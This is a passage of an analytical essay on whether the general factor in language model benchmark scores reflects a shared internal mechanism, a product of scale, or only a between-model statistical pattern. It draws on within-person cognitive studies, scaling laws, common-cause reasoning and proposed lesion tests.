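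Adolf and Fried (2019), in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, replied that group and individual results can agree to different degrees. Part of a group result may hold for individuals once researchers account for what makes the individuals different or unstable. This idea, called conditional equivalence, comes from *Toward a Unified Framework for the Study of Between-Person and Within-Person Structures* (Voelkle, Brose and colleagues, 2014), which gives the example of measuring anxiety by nervousness, trembling and sweating. Trembling is a poor sign of anxiety in a patient with Parkinson's disease, and sweating is a poor sign on a hot day. A model that allows for these exceptions might fit both the group and its members.

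A weaker requirement than ergodicity may also be enough for some purposes, namely that the link between the hidden variable and scores is the same for everyone and on every occasion. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, showed that this can hold even when people differ in their typical level on the hidden variable. GPT-2 XL and Claude Opus 4.5 could then have very different averages and still meet the requirement. But with a single factor, all the lasting differences in their scores would have to come from that factor. The "Claudiness" pattern, if real, would count against this.

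These replies qualify the second view, but they don't justify inferring a mechanism from a leaderboard. Testing whether conditional equivalence holds requires data from within individuals. Voelkle and colleagues explain that if Spearman was right that mental tests draw on a common "mental energy", a person should do better on verbal, numerical and spatial tests alike on days when that energy is high. Psychologists have since looked for this pattern by giving people the same cognitive tasks on 100 occasions.

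### When the individual is a file

Much of the difficulty with studying people is practical, and some of it disappears with language models. A frozen model that keeps no memory between conversations starts from the same state each time, so we can ask it the same question a thousand times without earlier attempts affecting later ones. Doing this with John would have required wiping his memory. If many models at the same level on the factor answer a question correctly 70 percent of the time overall, we can find out whether each model is right 70 percent of the time or whether some are always right and others always wrong.

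Freezing a model also ensures stationarity, as long as the prompts and settings stay the same, but it doesn't ensure homogeneity across models. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues remark that physicists can treat all electrons as interchangeable but psychologists can't treat people that way. Copies of one model are interchangeable like electrons, but two different models may not be.

Repeated testing alone reveals little about what a model's abilities share. If only the random choice of words varies between runs, luck on the mathematics test is independent of luck on the law test, so the within-model covariance is zero whatever the model contains. As with the perfectly stable trait, a mechanism could contribute to every answer and still produce no covariance, because it works equally well in every run. So failing to find a general factor within one unaltered model would not show that it lacks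 a general mechanism.

Researchers therefore have to vary something that could affect both tests, such as the prompt or the model's parameters. The result depends on what they vary. A limit on answer length may lower nearly all scores, while damage to a few neurons may lower only one, so a model has no single within-model structure to find.

Copies also let researchers observe what would have happened without an intervention. In a clinical trial, nobody sees how a patient who took the drug would have done without it. Adolf and Fried point out that random assignment works around this problem, but gives only the effect on an average person. With a language model, researchers can alter one copy, leave another unchanged and compare the two directly.

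This gives the mechanism view a test similar to the platform shoes. In the invented table, raising a model by one standard deviation on the factor should add about 12.6 points in mathematics, 12.6 in programming and 5.5 in law, because these are the loadings multiplied by the tests' standard deviations. If researchers changed one part of a model and its scores moved in these proportions, that part would be a candidate for the general mechanism. If only mathematics improved, they would not have changed the factor. The test is weak unless the change is confined to a limited part of the model, because storing every parameter less precisely could lower all the scores together even if the model's abilities had no part in common.

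## What repeated testing of people showed

In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) used data from the COGITO project to test whether a person's scores on different tasks rise and fall together from day to day, as Spearman's "mental energy" would imply. They knew of no earlier study that had thoroughly compared the within-person and between-person structures of mental abilities.

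### A hundred days of tests

The participants were 101 adults aged 20 to 31. Each came to a laboratory up to six days a week and completed about 100 sessions, which took 197 days on average. They earned between €1,450 and €1,950.

The study analysed nine tasks, three each for perceptual speed, episodic memory and working memory. In one perceptual speed task, participants decided as fast as they could whether two strings of five digits were identical. In one episodic memory task, they recalled a list of 36 nouns in order. In one task for working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, they kept four digits in mind and updated them with a series of additions and subtractions.

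A task can't distinguish a person's good days from their bad ones if they always get it right or always guess. Schmiedek and colleagues therefore set the speed of the memory tasks for each person based on an initial round of testing, then kept it constant.

Nine tasks form 36 pairs. For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the tasks in each pair across that person's own sessions, giving a within-person matrix. They compared it with a between-person matrix, calculated across all 101 people in the initial round. Everyone had taken the memory tasks at every speed in that round, so the researchers could calculate each participant's between-person matrix using the same speeds as in their daily sessions.

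### How far apart the matrices were

To compare two matrices, the study used Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much information we lose if we describe data with one statistical distribution when they actually follow another. The researchers added the losses in both directions. For just two tasks, which correlate at *r* in one matrix and at *s* in the other, their measure comes to:

*divergence = 2(1 − rs)/(1 − r²) + 2(1 − rs)/(1 − s²) − 4*

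If *r* and *s* are equal, each fraction is 2 and the divergence is zero. Correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 give a divergence of 2.67. A gap of 0.2 produces a larger divergence when the correlations are high. The divergence is 0.08 for correlations of 0 and 0.2, and 1.35 for 0.7 and 0.9.

On average, a participant's within-person matrix diverged from the between-person matrix by 5.90. In simulations where the true structures were the same, the divergence was 0.85, because 100 days of data give only an estimate of a person's correlations. No participant's 95 percent confidence interval included 0.85. Participants' matrices also diverged from each other, by 6.84 on average, so the participants did not all share one structure that differed from the group's.

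For comparison, Schmiedek and colleagues calculated the divergence for two altered versions of the between-person matrix. Setting all the correlations between tasks of different abilities to zero, which removes the general factor, gave 0.80. Making the three abilities correlate perfectly, as if they were one, gave 11.36. The average participant's 5.90 is about midway between these figures, but the measure weights high correlations so heavily that this doesn't place the average participant midway between having separate abilities and having a single one. The 0.80 is more informative, because it shows that participants' divergences would have been much smaller if they had differed from the group only by lacking a general factor. Correlations between tasks of the same ability must therefore have differed too.

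### A weaker general factor

The study also looked at how evenly the nine tasks contributed to the first principal component. The squares of the component's weights add up to 1, so nine equal weights of one third would add up to 3, the highest possible sum. Between people, the weights added up to 2.93, so all the tasks contributed almost equally. Within people, the average sum was 2.08.

Practice produced part of even this weaker pattern. If someone improves at every task over six months, their scores on those tasks will correlate over time, even if their good and bad days differ from task to task. To remove these trends, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's scores and analysed only the ups and downs around it. The average sum then fell to 1.06, which means the weights were very uneven or some were negative. The sum measures how general the component is, not how much variance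 it accounts for, but a component with weights like these is hardly general.

Correlations between people were also of little use for predicting one person's good and bad days. The researchers predicted each of a person's scores in a session from the other eight. With trends removed, the between-person matrix predicted scores on almost all the tasks no better than guessing the person's usual score did. The person's own matrix gave the best predictions. It had the advantage of being calculated from the same sessions it was used to predict, but that doesn't explain why the between-person matrix did so poorly.

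### What working memory had in common with the rest

Schmiedek and colleagues then averaged the matrices across participants and fitted a model with a factor for each ability and a general factor above them. The abilities had these loadings on the general factor:

| Ability | Between people | Within people | Within people, trends removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual speed | 0.27 | 0.55 | −0.06 |
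| Episodic memory | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Working memory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The general factor was the same as the working memory factor, both for differences between people and for changes within one person. This fits the theory that working memory limits performance on many other tasks. It is also the study's best evidence that some of the structure found between people holds within a person.

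This is still limited evidence for a mechanism. As in the first section's invented table, three loadings can reproduce three correlations exactly, so this part of the model was almost certain to fit. Working memory's loading of 1.00 means that speed and episodic memory have nothing in common beyond what each shares with working memory. With trends removed, the working memory tasks also had little in common with each other, as their loadings on their own factor were only 0.16 to 0.44.

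A structure found in averaged matrices doesn't have to hold for any particular participant either. Schmiedek and colleagues suggest that people may use different strategies on particular tasks and change them over time, which could hide a common influence of working memory. Aschenbrenner, Xi and colleagues (2025) combined COGITO with three other datasets in *Cognitive variability in healthy and impaired older adults* and also concluded that fluctuations in working memory depend heavily on the situation.

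### One resource, two opposite correlations

A general mechanism can even make two scores move in opposite directions within a person. von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020) explain this in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* with the example of typing. Good typists are both faster and more accurate than poor ones, but a typist who hurries makes more mistakes. In a simple version, where *A* is a typist's skill and *d* is how much that typist favours speed on a given page:

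*speed = A + d*

*accuracy = A − d*

Typists differ in skill (*A*), which makes speed and accuracy correlate positively between people. For any one typist, *A* stays the same and only *d* varies, so the correlation is negative even though both scores still depend on skill.

Ergodic subspace analysis identifies combinations of measures that vary mostly between people, mostly within them, or about equally in both ways. Suppose that speed and accuracy each have a variance of 1 both between and within typists, and that they correlate at 0.5 between typists and −0.5 within them. The variance of their sum is then 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 between typists and 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 within them. The sum's score is the between-person share of its variance minus the within-person share, which is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. The difference between speed and accuracy has the opposite shares, so its score is −0.5. A score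 near zero means that a combination varies about equally between and within people.

With trends removed, the COGITO tasks gave two combinations that varied mostly between people, three that varied about equally between and within people, and four that varied mostly within people. The combination that varied most between people had positive weights on all nine tasks, like a general factor. After the method put the two levels on a common scale, about 66 percent of this combination's variation was between people and 34 percent was within them (a score of 0.314). The general factor was therefore weaker within people but still present.

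The combination that varied most within people had a score of −0.542 and mainly contrasted the number version of the speed task with the letter version. von Oertzen and colleagues conclude that people who did better on one of these tasks on a given day did worse on the other, perhaps because they were dividing a limited resource. This seems too strong, because the score means only that the gap between the two tasks varied more within people, relative to how much it varied between people. In Schmiedek and colleagues' model of the same data with trends removed, the three speed tasks had loadings of 0.44 to 0.63 on a common factor. This implies correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4, so on average scores on the tasks tended to rise and fall together.

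Naefgen and Gaschler (2022) propose in *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* that a negative correlation within people suggests a limited resource, while a positive one suggests a common factor that helps with both tasks without being used up. For example, aircraft inspectors became both faster and more accurate when the area they were searching had clear boundaries. A limited resource and a common factor can also occur together, because a system that divides a resource between tasks may vary in how efficiently it works.

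### Practice, noise and time

Practice changed what some of the tasks measured. Before the 100 sessions, the working memory factor correlated at 0.82 to 0.96 with reasoning on a standard paper test, depending on how fast the tasks ran. Afterwards, the correlations were 0.50 to 0.68. Removing trends from the scores can't correct for this change.

Schmiedek and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with between-person matrices from a final round of testing. These differed from the initial between-person matrices by an average of 4.15, so the structure between people also changed. But the within-person matrices were even further from the final matrices than from the initial ones, with an average divergence of 9.77, or 14.08 after removing trends. So practice alone is unlikely to explain why the within-person and between-person matrices differed.

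Removing trends also removes real changes that last several weeks, such as those caused by a long illness, because the smooth curve follows them too. These changes might well affect every task.

Random error is a more serious problem, because a test can be reliable for comparing people but much less reliable for tracking one person from day to day. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Cognition in Clinical and Community Samples* treats the two kinds of reliability separately for this reason. Suppose a test has an error variance of 10, real differences between people have a variance of 90, and one person's real daily changes have a variance of 10. The test's reliability is then 0.9 between people and 0.5 within that person. If the underlying abilities correlated at 0.8 at both levels, two such tests would correlate at 0.72 between people and only 0.40 within one person.

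All nine COGITO tasks showed real changes from day to day, beyond the variation within a single session. Other studies have also found large changes. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (Vaughan and Birney, 2023) cites one study of tasks such as vocabulary and reasoning in which the median ratio of within-person to between-person variability was 0.54. Real changes can still be measured with a lot of error, though, so random error is probably part of why the general factor is weak within people.

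Random error can't account for everything. It lowers correlations, yet before trends were removed, the working memory tasks loaded more strongly on their own factor within people (0.54 to 0.65) than between them (0.46 to 0.50). Error alone would also be unlikely to produce such different patterns from one participant to the next.

For some pairs of tasks, a correlation between people also appears within people. In *Reliability and Validity of Noncognitive Ecological Momentary Assessment Survey Response Times*, people who were quick at a symbol-matching task also tended to answer survey questions quickly, with a correlation of 0.58. Within people, the correlation ranged from 0.29 to 0.58, depending on the kind of question. Both tasks measure speed, however. In *Workers’ whole day workload and next day cognitive performance*, 56 workers showed no significant link from day to day between processing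 speed and sustained attention.

Time scale also matters, because differences between adults build up over years of schooling, practice and development, while COGITO followed people for about half a year. Schmiedek and colleagues point out that someone might favour one task on some days and a second task on others. That person's scores on the two tasks would correlate negatively from day to day, even though both would improve over the years.

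### A mechanism that never varies

A weak general factor in repeated tests of the same person doesn't show that the person lacks a general mechanism, because correlations reveal a mechanism only to the extent that it varies. The same is true of an unaltered language model.

Suppose two test scores are each the sum of the quality of one shared mechanism and a separate remainder with a variance of 1. If the mechanism's quality has a variance of 3 between people, the tests correlate at 3/4, or 0.75. If it has a variance of 0.1 from day to day within one person, they correlate at 0.1/1.1, or 0.09. If it never changes, the correlation is zero. The mechanism contributes to both scores in the same way in all three cases. Naefgen and Gaschler accept that their proposal has this limit.

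Correlations between people can't reveal a mechanism that works equally well in everyone, even if nobody could answer any question without it. Correlations between language models likewise can't reveal the architecture that the models share.

COGITO is therefore evidence against one version of the mechanism view, in which a single resource varies from day to day and raises or lowers performance on every task. It does not rule out another version, in which people differ in the quality of a mechanism that hardly changes over half a year.

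## The view that scale produces the factor from outside

Language models differ in size far more than people do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models and found that those at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much training computation as those at the 5th. On the view that scale produces the general factor, this spread is the main reason scores correlate. Larger models trained on more data do better at nearly everything, so a model that is good at law is usually good at programming too, even if nothing inside it connects the two abilities.

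Kearns states this view most clearly in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which treats model size as an "exogenous upstream cause" of a model's capabilities. Size is exogenous because developers choose it, and upstream because it precedes all the abilities it affects. Kearns suspects that the dominant factors in earlier studies, including Ilić and Gignac's, were stand-ins for size. Psychologists' factor models don't include such a variable because human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count.

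The way developers train models makes it plausible that scale improves many abilities at once. The error a model makes in predicting text falls along a fairly regular curve as developers add parameters and data. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give the usual formula:

*error ≈ E + A/s^α + B/t^β*

*s* is the number of parameters, *t* is the number of pieces of text used in training, and *E* is the error that remains at any scale. The other letters are positive constants that researchers estimate from data. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is roughly 6 × *s* × *t*. The text includes contracts, proofs and computer code, so a model that predicts all of it better will probably do better on tests of each.

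### Correlations from compute alone

A simple formal model shows how much correlation scale could produce. Let *x* be the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute, so that *x* goes up by 1 whenever compute goes up tenfold. The model's score on task *j* is:

*score on task j = a_j + b·x + e_j*

The constant *a_j* reflects how easy the task is, and *b* is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. The noise, *e_j*, covers everything else that affects the score and is independent from task to task.

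Two tasks have only *x* in common, so the covariance of their scores is *b*² times the variance of *x*. Each score's own variance is that same amount plus the variance of the noise. If *σ* is the standard deviation of *x* across models and *s_e* is the standard deviation of the noise, the correlation between any two tasks is:

*r = b²σ² / (b²σ² + s_e²)*

Suppose *b* is 10 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. If *σ* is 1, about two thirds of the models use between a tenth and ten times the typical amount of compute, and the correlation is 100/125, or 0.80. If *σ* is 0.3, about two thirds use within a factor of two of the typical amount, and the correlation falls to 9/34, or 0.26. If all the models use the same amount, the correlation is zero.

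With ten such tasks, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 9*r*)/10 of the variance:

| Spread of log compute (*σ*) | Correlation between tasks | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 34% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% |

The tasks and the way compute affects them are the same in every row, and only the models differ. With a wide enough range of models, the results come close to the 0.79 and 79.4 percent that Zhu found on a real leaderboard.

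The equation also has the same form as the factor model in the first section, with log compute in place of the hidden variable. A factor analysis of these scores would therefore find one general factor, and a model's value on it would be its log compute on a different scale, apart from estimation error.

Tasks don't have to improve at the same rate for scale to produce the factor. With *σ* at 1, a task that gains 10 points per tenfold increase in scale has a loading of 0.89, and one that gains 5 points has a loading of 0.71. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that models' own factual knowledge rose about twice as steeply with the logarithm of parameter count as their linguistic competence did. The logarithm of parameter count explained 81 percent of the variance in factual knowledge but only about 50 percent in linguistic competence.

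Spread also matters in real tables. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024. Benchmarks may disagree about which of two models is better when both were released within such a narrow period.

### How much compute explains in practice

Mertens and colleagues estimated the real slope for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They measured scores in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after correcting for guessing. Tenfold more compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, controlling for release date and developer. That would raise a score of 10 percent to about 20, or a score of 50 percent to about 69. The 95th percentile of compute was 1,321 times the 5th, which implies a *σ* of about 0.95 if log compute follows a normal curve, close to the value in the first row of the table.

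Compute explains progress among the best models especially well. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Training compute rose by a factor of about 5,000, based on an outside estimate for GPT-4.5, and that increase alone predicts a gain of 2.9.

Across all 809 models, though, compute accounted for only 32 percent of the variation in scores. Another 47 percent was unrelated to compute, release date or developer. If compute explained 32 percent of the variance on every task and the rest were independent across tasks, the tasks would correlate at 0.32. The correlations in published tables are more than twice as high.

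Parameter count has the same problem. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language problems. The logarithm of parameter count explained between 12 and 52 percent of the variance on each task. In the formal model, no two tasks could therefore correlate at more than 0.52, but the actual rank correlations averaged 0.64.

Kearns's own test of whether the general factor is a stand-in for size is also less clear than it first appears. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor with 72 percent of the shared variance, and parameter count explained 47 percent of the variation in that factor. When Kearns added size to the factor model and replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, the dominant factor was replaced by two, with 41 and 36 percent of the shared variance. But a factor model with the curve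 and without size gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 percent, so the split seems to come from the curve and to have little to do with size.

So these figures don't fit the simplest version of the view, in which one measured quantity such as compute produces all the correlation. A defender can reply that better data or a better training method, which also come from outside the model, could raise scores on many tasks too. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency even between models from the same developer. After they allowed for date and developer, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match models at the 90th. Efficiency is another shared influence if the efficient models are efficient on every task, but it acts like noise if each is efficient on only a few. Separate results for individual benchmarks aren't enough to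 tell which is the case.

### Ten sealed modules

Suppose a company builds every model from ten separate modules, one for each task. A label on each question sends it to the right module. The modules share no parameters or training text and aren't connected to each other, so nothing that happens in one can affect another. Some models get a large budget and others a small one, but the company always divides a model's budget equally among its ten modules.

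Each module gets a tenth of the model's compute, so its log compute is exactly 1 below the model's in every case. This changes only the constant *a_j* in the equation. With the same slope, noise and spread as in the first row of the table, the ten scores correlate at 0.80 and the first component explains 82 percent of the variance. Deleting the mathematics module would not change the other nine scores, but someone who saw only the scores would find a strong general factor and might well conclude that the models had a general ability.

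This case is more extreme than Thomson's bonds because the tests share no components. The closest published counterpart is Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where each "percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". If some developers spent more on programming and less on vision and mathematics, a second, weaker component would appear, much like "Claudiness".

No developer builds language models like this, and a transformer's shared layers make complete separation unlikely. But the argument holds even if no such model exists. If sealed modules can produce a strong general factor, then finding one is not enough to establish that a model has a unified mechanism.

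### Screening off

In a 1956 book, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a general rule for cases like this. If two events happen together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause. Once we take that cause into account, the two events are independent, which Reichenbach called "screening off."

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady often eat together, and on 10 percent of nights the food is tainted. Each then has an 80 percent chance of falling ill, compared with 10 percent on other nights. Overall, each is ill on 17 percent of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9 percent of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 percent. On nights with tainted food, both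 fall ill 64 percent of the time, which is the rate expected if their illnesses were independent on those nights (0.8 × 0.8). Someone who already knew whether the food was tainted would learn nothing about the leading man's health from hearing that the leading lady was ill.

In the formal model, compute corresponds to the tainted food. If the scale view is right, then, scores on different tasks should be uncorrelated among models of the same scale. Researchers can test this by comparing such models or by controlling for scale statistically. In the data so far, a good deal of correlation remains.

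Holding compute constant requires comparing models with nearly equal compute. Unlike food, which is either tainted or not, compute can take many values, so sorting models into "small" and "large" does not hold it constant. If log compute is normally distributed with *σ* = 1 and we split the models at the average, the correlation within each half is still 0.59, because compute still varies a great deal within each group.

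Even an exact comparison removes only the effect of the common cause that researchers have measured. Suppose the quality of the training data also affects every task, independently of compute, and contributes a variance of 25 to each score. Among models with equal compute, two tasks would then correlate at 25/50, or 0.50, even if every model consisted of sealed modules. To remove this correlation, researchers would have to hold data quality constant too, but developers rarely publish enough about their data for this.

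Two quantities can also be correlated just because both rise over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who noted that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries. Years with high water therefore tend to have expensive bread, although the two have no significant common cause. Scores in mathematics and programming could likewise both rise with release date because different teams kept improving each skill. Krakauer makes a related point about language models, which are not independent draws from a population because developers design each one to improve on earlier ones. Later models therefore tend to be better than earlier ones at everything.

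A variable can also screen off two scores without causing either. If the electricity bill for a training run tracked compute perfectly, models with equal bills would have uncorrelated scores in the formal model, but paying more for the same electricity would not improve a model. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that a real common cause doesn't always screen off its effects. This matters for conclusions about scale because scale may affect scores through something else that also varies.

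### Where the differences come from and how they act

The main reply to the scale view is that the factor can have an external cause and still work through an internal mechanism. Some athletes are better than others at running, rowing and cycling because they train more. Training may strengthen the heart, which all three sports depend on, or it may build separate muscles and skills for each sport. In either case the differences between athletes come from training, so knowing their origin doesn't show how they affect performance.

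Scale could cause most of the differences in language models' scores and still act through a single mechanism. A larger model might, for example, keep better track of relevant information in a long text, which could help it with contracts, proofs and programs. The scale view and the mechanism view would then both be partly right, since scale would cause the differences by improving a shared mechanism. With ten sealed modules, scale would still cause the differences, but it would act through each module separately.

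Suppose we change the formal model so that all ten tasks depend on one mechanism, whose quality equals log compute plus a deviation with a standard deviation of 0.3, because some training runs go better than others. Each score is now a constant plus 10 times this quality plus the usual noise. With a *σ* of 1, the tasks correlate at 109/134, or 0.81, compared with 0.80 for sealed modules. This difference is far too small to tell the two cases apart on a leaderboard.

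The two cases differ at equal compute. The sealed modules give a correlation of zero, while the shared mechanism gives 9/34, or 0.26, because its quality still varies. But a correlation of zero at equal compute would not rule out a unified mechanism, since the correlation would also be zero if compute determined the mechanism's quality exactly. A positive correlation would not establish a unified mechanism either, because data quality or some other outside influence could produce it.

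Some studies of scale do assume that compute affects scores indirectly. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) suppose that compute raises a few underlying capabilities, which determine benchmark results, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. But they calculate these capabilities from benchmark scores, so their method does not identify any part of a model that corresponds to them.

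Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, come closer to a claim about how scale improves benchmark scores. They analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and separated a general factor, *g*, from factors specific to each benchmark. The general factor rose by 1.05 for every tenfold increase in parameters. For five of the six benchmarks, the specific factor hardly changed with size, with slopes between −0.08 and 0.13. They conclude that a benchmark's apparent improvement with scale can be "mediated primarily through *g*".

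This view is statistically right, but sealed modules would give the same result. Anything that raises all ten modules together goes into the general factor, leaving only independent noise in the specific parts. The sixth benchmark, MMLU-Pro, is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the view. Its specific part rose by 0.52 per tenfold increase in parameters, which should not happen if the general factor were only size. Hardy and colleagues take this to mean that larger models gain knowledge beyond their general improvement.

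To find the route, researchers have to change something inside a model while keeping its scale the same. If they do this by damaging parts of the model, they also have to control the amount of damage. Otherwise, when some copies are damaged more heavily than others, the severity of the damage can lower all the scores together, just as scale raises them together.

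## What each view predicts and where they disagree

People who agree about the scores can still mean at least four things by "the factor exists in each model".

The strongest claim is that a model has a bottleneck, one part or process that every task uses. For example, a single group of attention heads might find the relevant information in every prompt, whether the prompt contains a contract or a proof. If those heads worked badly, the model would do badly at everything.

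A weaker claim is that many tasks share parts, but no part serves all of them. One group of neurons might do arithmetic for mathematics and programming questions, while another parses long sentences for law and history questions. This is Thomson's idea of bonds applied to a model. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, the correlations between human tests would disappear under this theory if psychologists could build tests that each measured only one attribute. If there were a bottleneck, the correlations would remain, because even these tests would depend on it. However, such tests seem impossible to build.

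Each model could also have separate parts that training improves together, as in the ten sealed modules. A high value on the factor would then mean only that all of a model's parts had been well trained.

Finally, the factor may be only a summary of scores, as in the formative models of g that *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* describes. Everyone can accept that it summarises them, so the disagreement is about whether it is anything more.

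The strict version of the mechanism view requires a bottleneck, while a looser version requires only parts that many tasks share. Ilić and Gignac conclude that their results suggest "the possibility of underlying general processes", which could mean either.

If differences between models cannot show what is inside one (the ergodicity view), only the summary is established and the rest remains open. On the strict scale view, scale improves separate parts together. A mixed version is also possible, in which scale improves a bottleneck or a set of shared parts.

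### Why one table of scores cannot decide

A leaderboard records one set of scores per model, at one point in time. Overlapping components and sealed modules can both produce a strong general factor in these scores without any bottleneck. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (VanderWeele and Batty, 2023) shows that separate factors that affect each other over time, as in mutualism, can also come to look like a single factor.

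In their main example, two hidden factors, *x* and *y*, are each measured by three tests. At every step, each factor keeps 0.8 of its own value and gains 0.35 of the other's:

*new x = 0.8x + 0.35y + noise*

*new y = 0.35x + 0.8y + noise*

If we ignore the noise, adding the two equations shows that the sum of the factors is multiplied by 1.15 at each step, and subtracting them shows that the difference is multiplied by 0.45. After three steps, the sum is about 1.5 times its original size and the difference is about 0.09 times its original size. If *x* and *y* start out unrelated and equally variable, their correlation is 0.73 after one step, 0.95 after two and 0.99 after three.

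VanderWeele and Batty simulated this with noise for 1,000 people, reducing the noise by a tenth at each step. At first, a statistical test overwhelmingly rejected a single factor. After five steps, the p-value was 0.57, so the test no longer detected a second factor. When the factors affected each other only weakly and the sample was 3,000 people, the test stopped detecting the second factor after about ten steps on average. With smaller samples, it stops sooner. The smallest simulated sample was 300 people, and the complete tables of language model scores described earlier have only 96 and 156 rows.

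VanderWeele and Batty also proved more generally that two factors that affect each other end up as at most one factor if the process settles down and the noise fades quickly enough. The same is true of any number of factors if each has a positive effect on all the others. The noise has to fade because new, independent variation can otherwise keep the factors distinct. They think it may fade enough in traits that vary a lot early in life and become stable by middle age.

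If a language model's abilities helped each other in this way during training, they would count as separate parts that improved together. No ability would depend on another once the model was frozen, so damaging one would leave the others intact.

Earlier data can help separate such factors. VanderWeele and Batty analysed answers to six questions about happiness and purpose in life from 1,209 employees of an insurance company. All six questions had loadings above 0.3 on both of two factors. When VanderWeele and Batty looked only at people who had been below the median in purpose and above it in happiness a year earlier, just one question still had loadings above 0.3 on both. Some of that separation may come from studying a narrower range of people. For language models, versions saved during training could provide the earlier data.

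### Predictions for four kinds of evidence

This table compares the three views, using the strict version of the scale view. A dagger (†) marks the cells where two views make the same prediction.

| Evidence | Mechanism view | Ergodicity view | Scale view |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor among models of equal scale | Weaker but still present † | No prediction | Absent if scale is the only outside cause; weaker but still present if others remain † |
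| Covariance across prompts within one model | Positive for all tasks, if the prompts affect the mechanism | Need not match the pattern between models † | Need not match the pattern between models † |
| Small lesions | At least one lowers all scores in proportion to their loadings | Drops need not follow the loadings † | Drops need not follow the loadings †; some lesions harm one ability and spare others |
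| Overlap of circuits | All tasks depend on a common part that works better in some models than in others | Any amount, possibly different in each model | Little, beyond basic steps such as reading the question |

The ergodicity view makes few predictions of its own because it is about what we can infer from the scores. It would be much less convincing if researchers kept finding the between-model pattern inside individual models. A mismatch would support its warning but would not show what the models contain instead.

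The evidence at equal scale is less decisive than it looks. Krakauer considers a factor among models released at about the same time the strongest evidence against a purely statistical explanation. It counts against the idea that the factor only reflects later models being better, but not against other outside influences such as data quality.

Lesion experiments and circuit analysis can distinguish the mechanism view from the strict scale view more directly. The mixed version, in which scale improves a shared mechanism, predicts the same lesion and circuit results as the mechanism view.

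Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, make a similar argument about people. They treat explanations of the positive manifold as causal models, which can fit the same test scores but predict different effects of brain damage.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test whether two tasks depend on the same neurons in a language model. The researchers identify the 0.1 percent of neurons most critical for one task. While the model works on a different task, they replace those neurons' values with what they would have been on an alternative version of the input. If both tasks depend on these neurons, the model should do worse on the second task.

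If the chosen neurons belong to a bottleneck, replacing them should disrupt every other task. If they belong to a part that only some tasks share, replacing them should disrupt only those tasks. If each task has its own part, replacing them should have little effect on other tasks. The experiment leaves out the task used to choose the neurons, because replacing neurons critical to a task would obviously affect it.

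Circuit overlap doesn't necessarily explain the general factor. All of a model's tasks may depend on the same early components for reading the question, but these components can't explain the general factor if they work equally well in every model.

### A test that joins the two levels

The test described earlier uses results from many models to predict what will happen in a single model. If the general factor is a quantity inside each model, weakening it in one model should lower that model's scores in proportion to the loadings calculated across models.

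VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, prove the general version of this result. Their test uses standardised scores, which here count how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average of all models. If an intervention lowers the factor value by *d* and does not affect the remainders, then:

*drop in score = loading × d*

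*drop in score / loading = d*

The second line must give the same number for every test. Here is an invented example in which researchers damage two copies of a model in different places:

| Test | Loading | Drop in copy A | Drop / loading | Drop in copy B | Drop / loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Programming | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
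| Spelling | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Copy A fits the prediction because its scores fell as if its factor value had dropped by half a standard deviation. Its mathematics score fell by 0.45 standard deviations, which is nine points if the standard deviation across models is 20 points.

Copy B does not fit, because all its scores fell by the same amount. Given the drop in programming, we would expect spelling to fall only half as much. The lesion may still have damaged something that all three tests need, such as the ability to read the question, but that would be a bottleneck rather than the quantity that the general factor measures.

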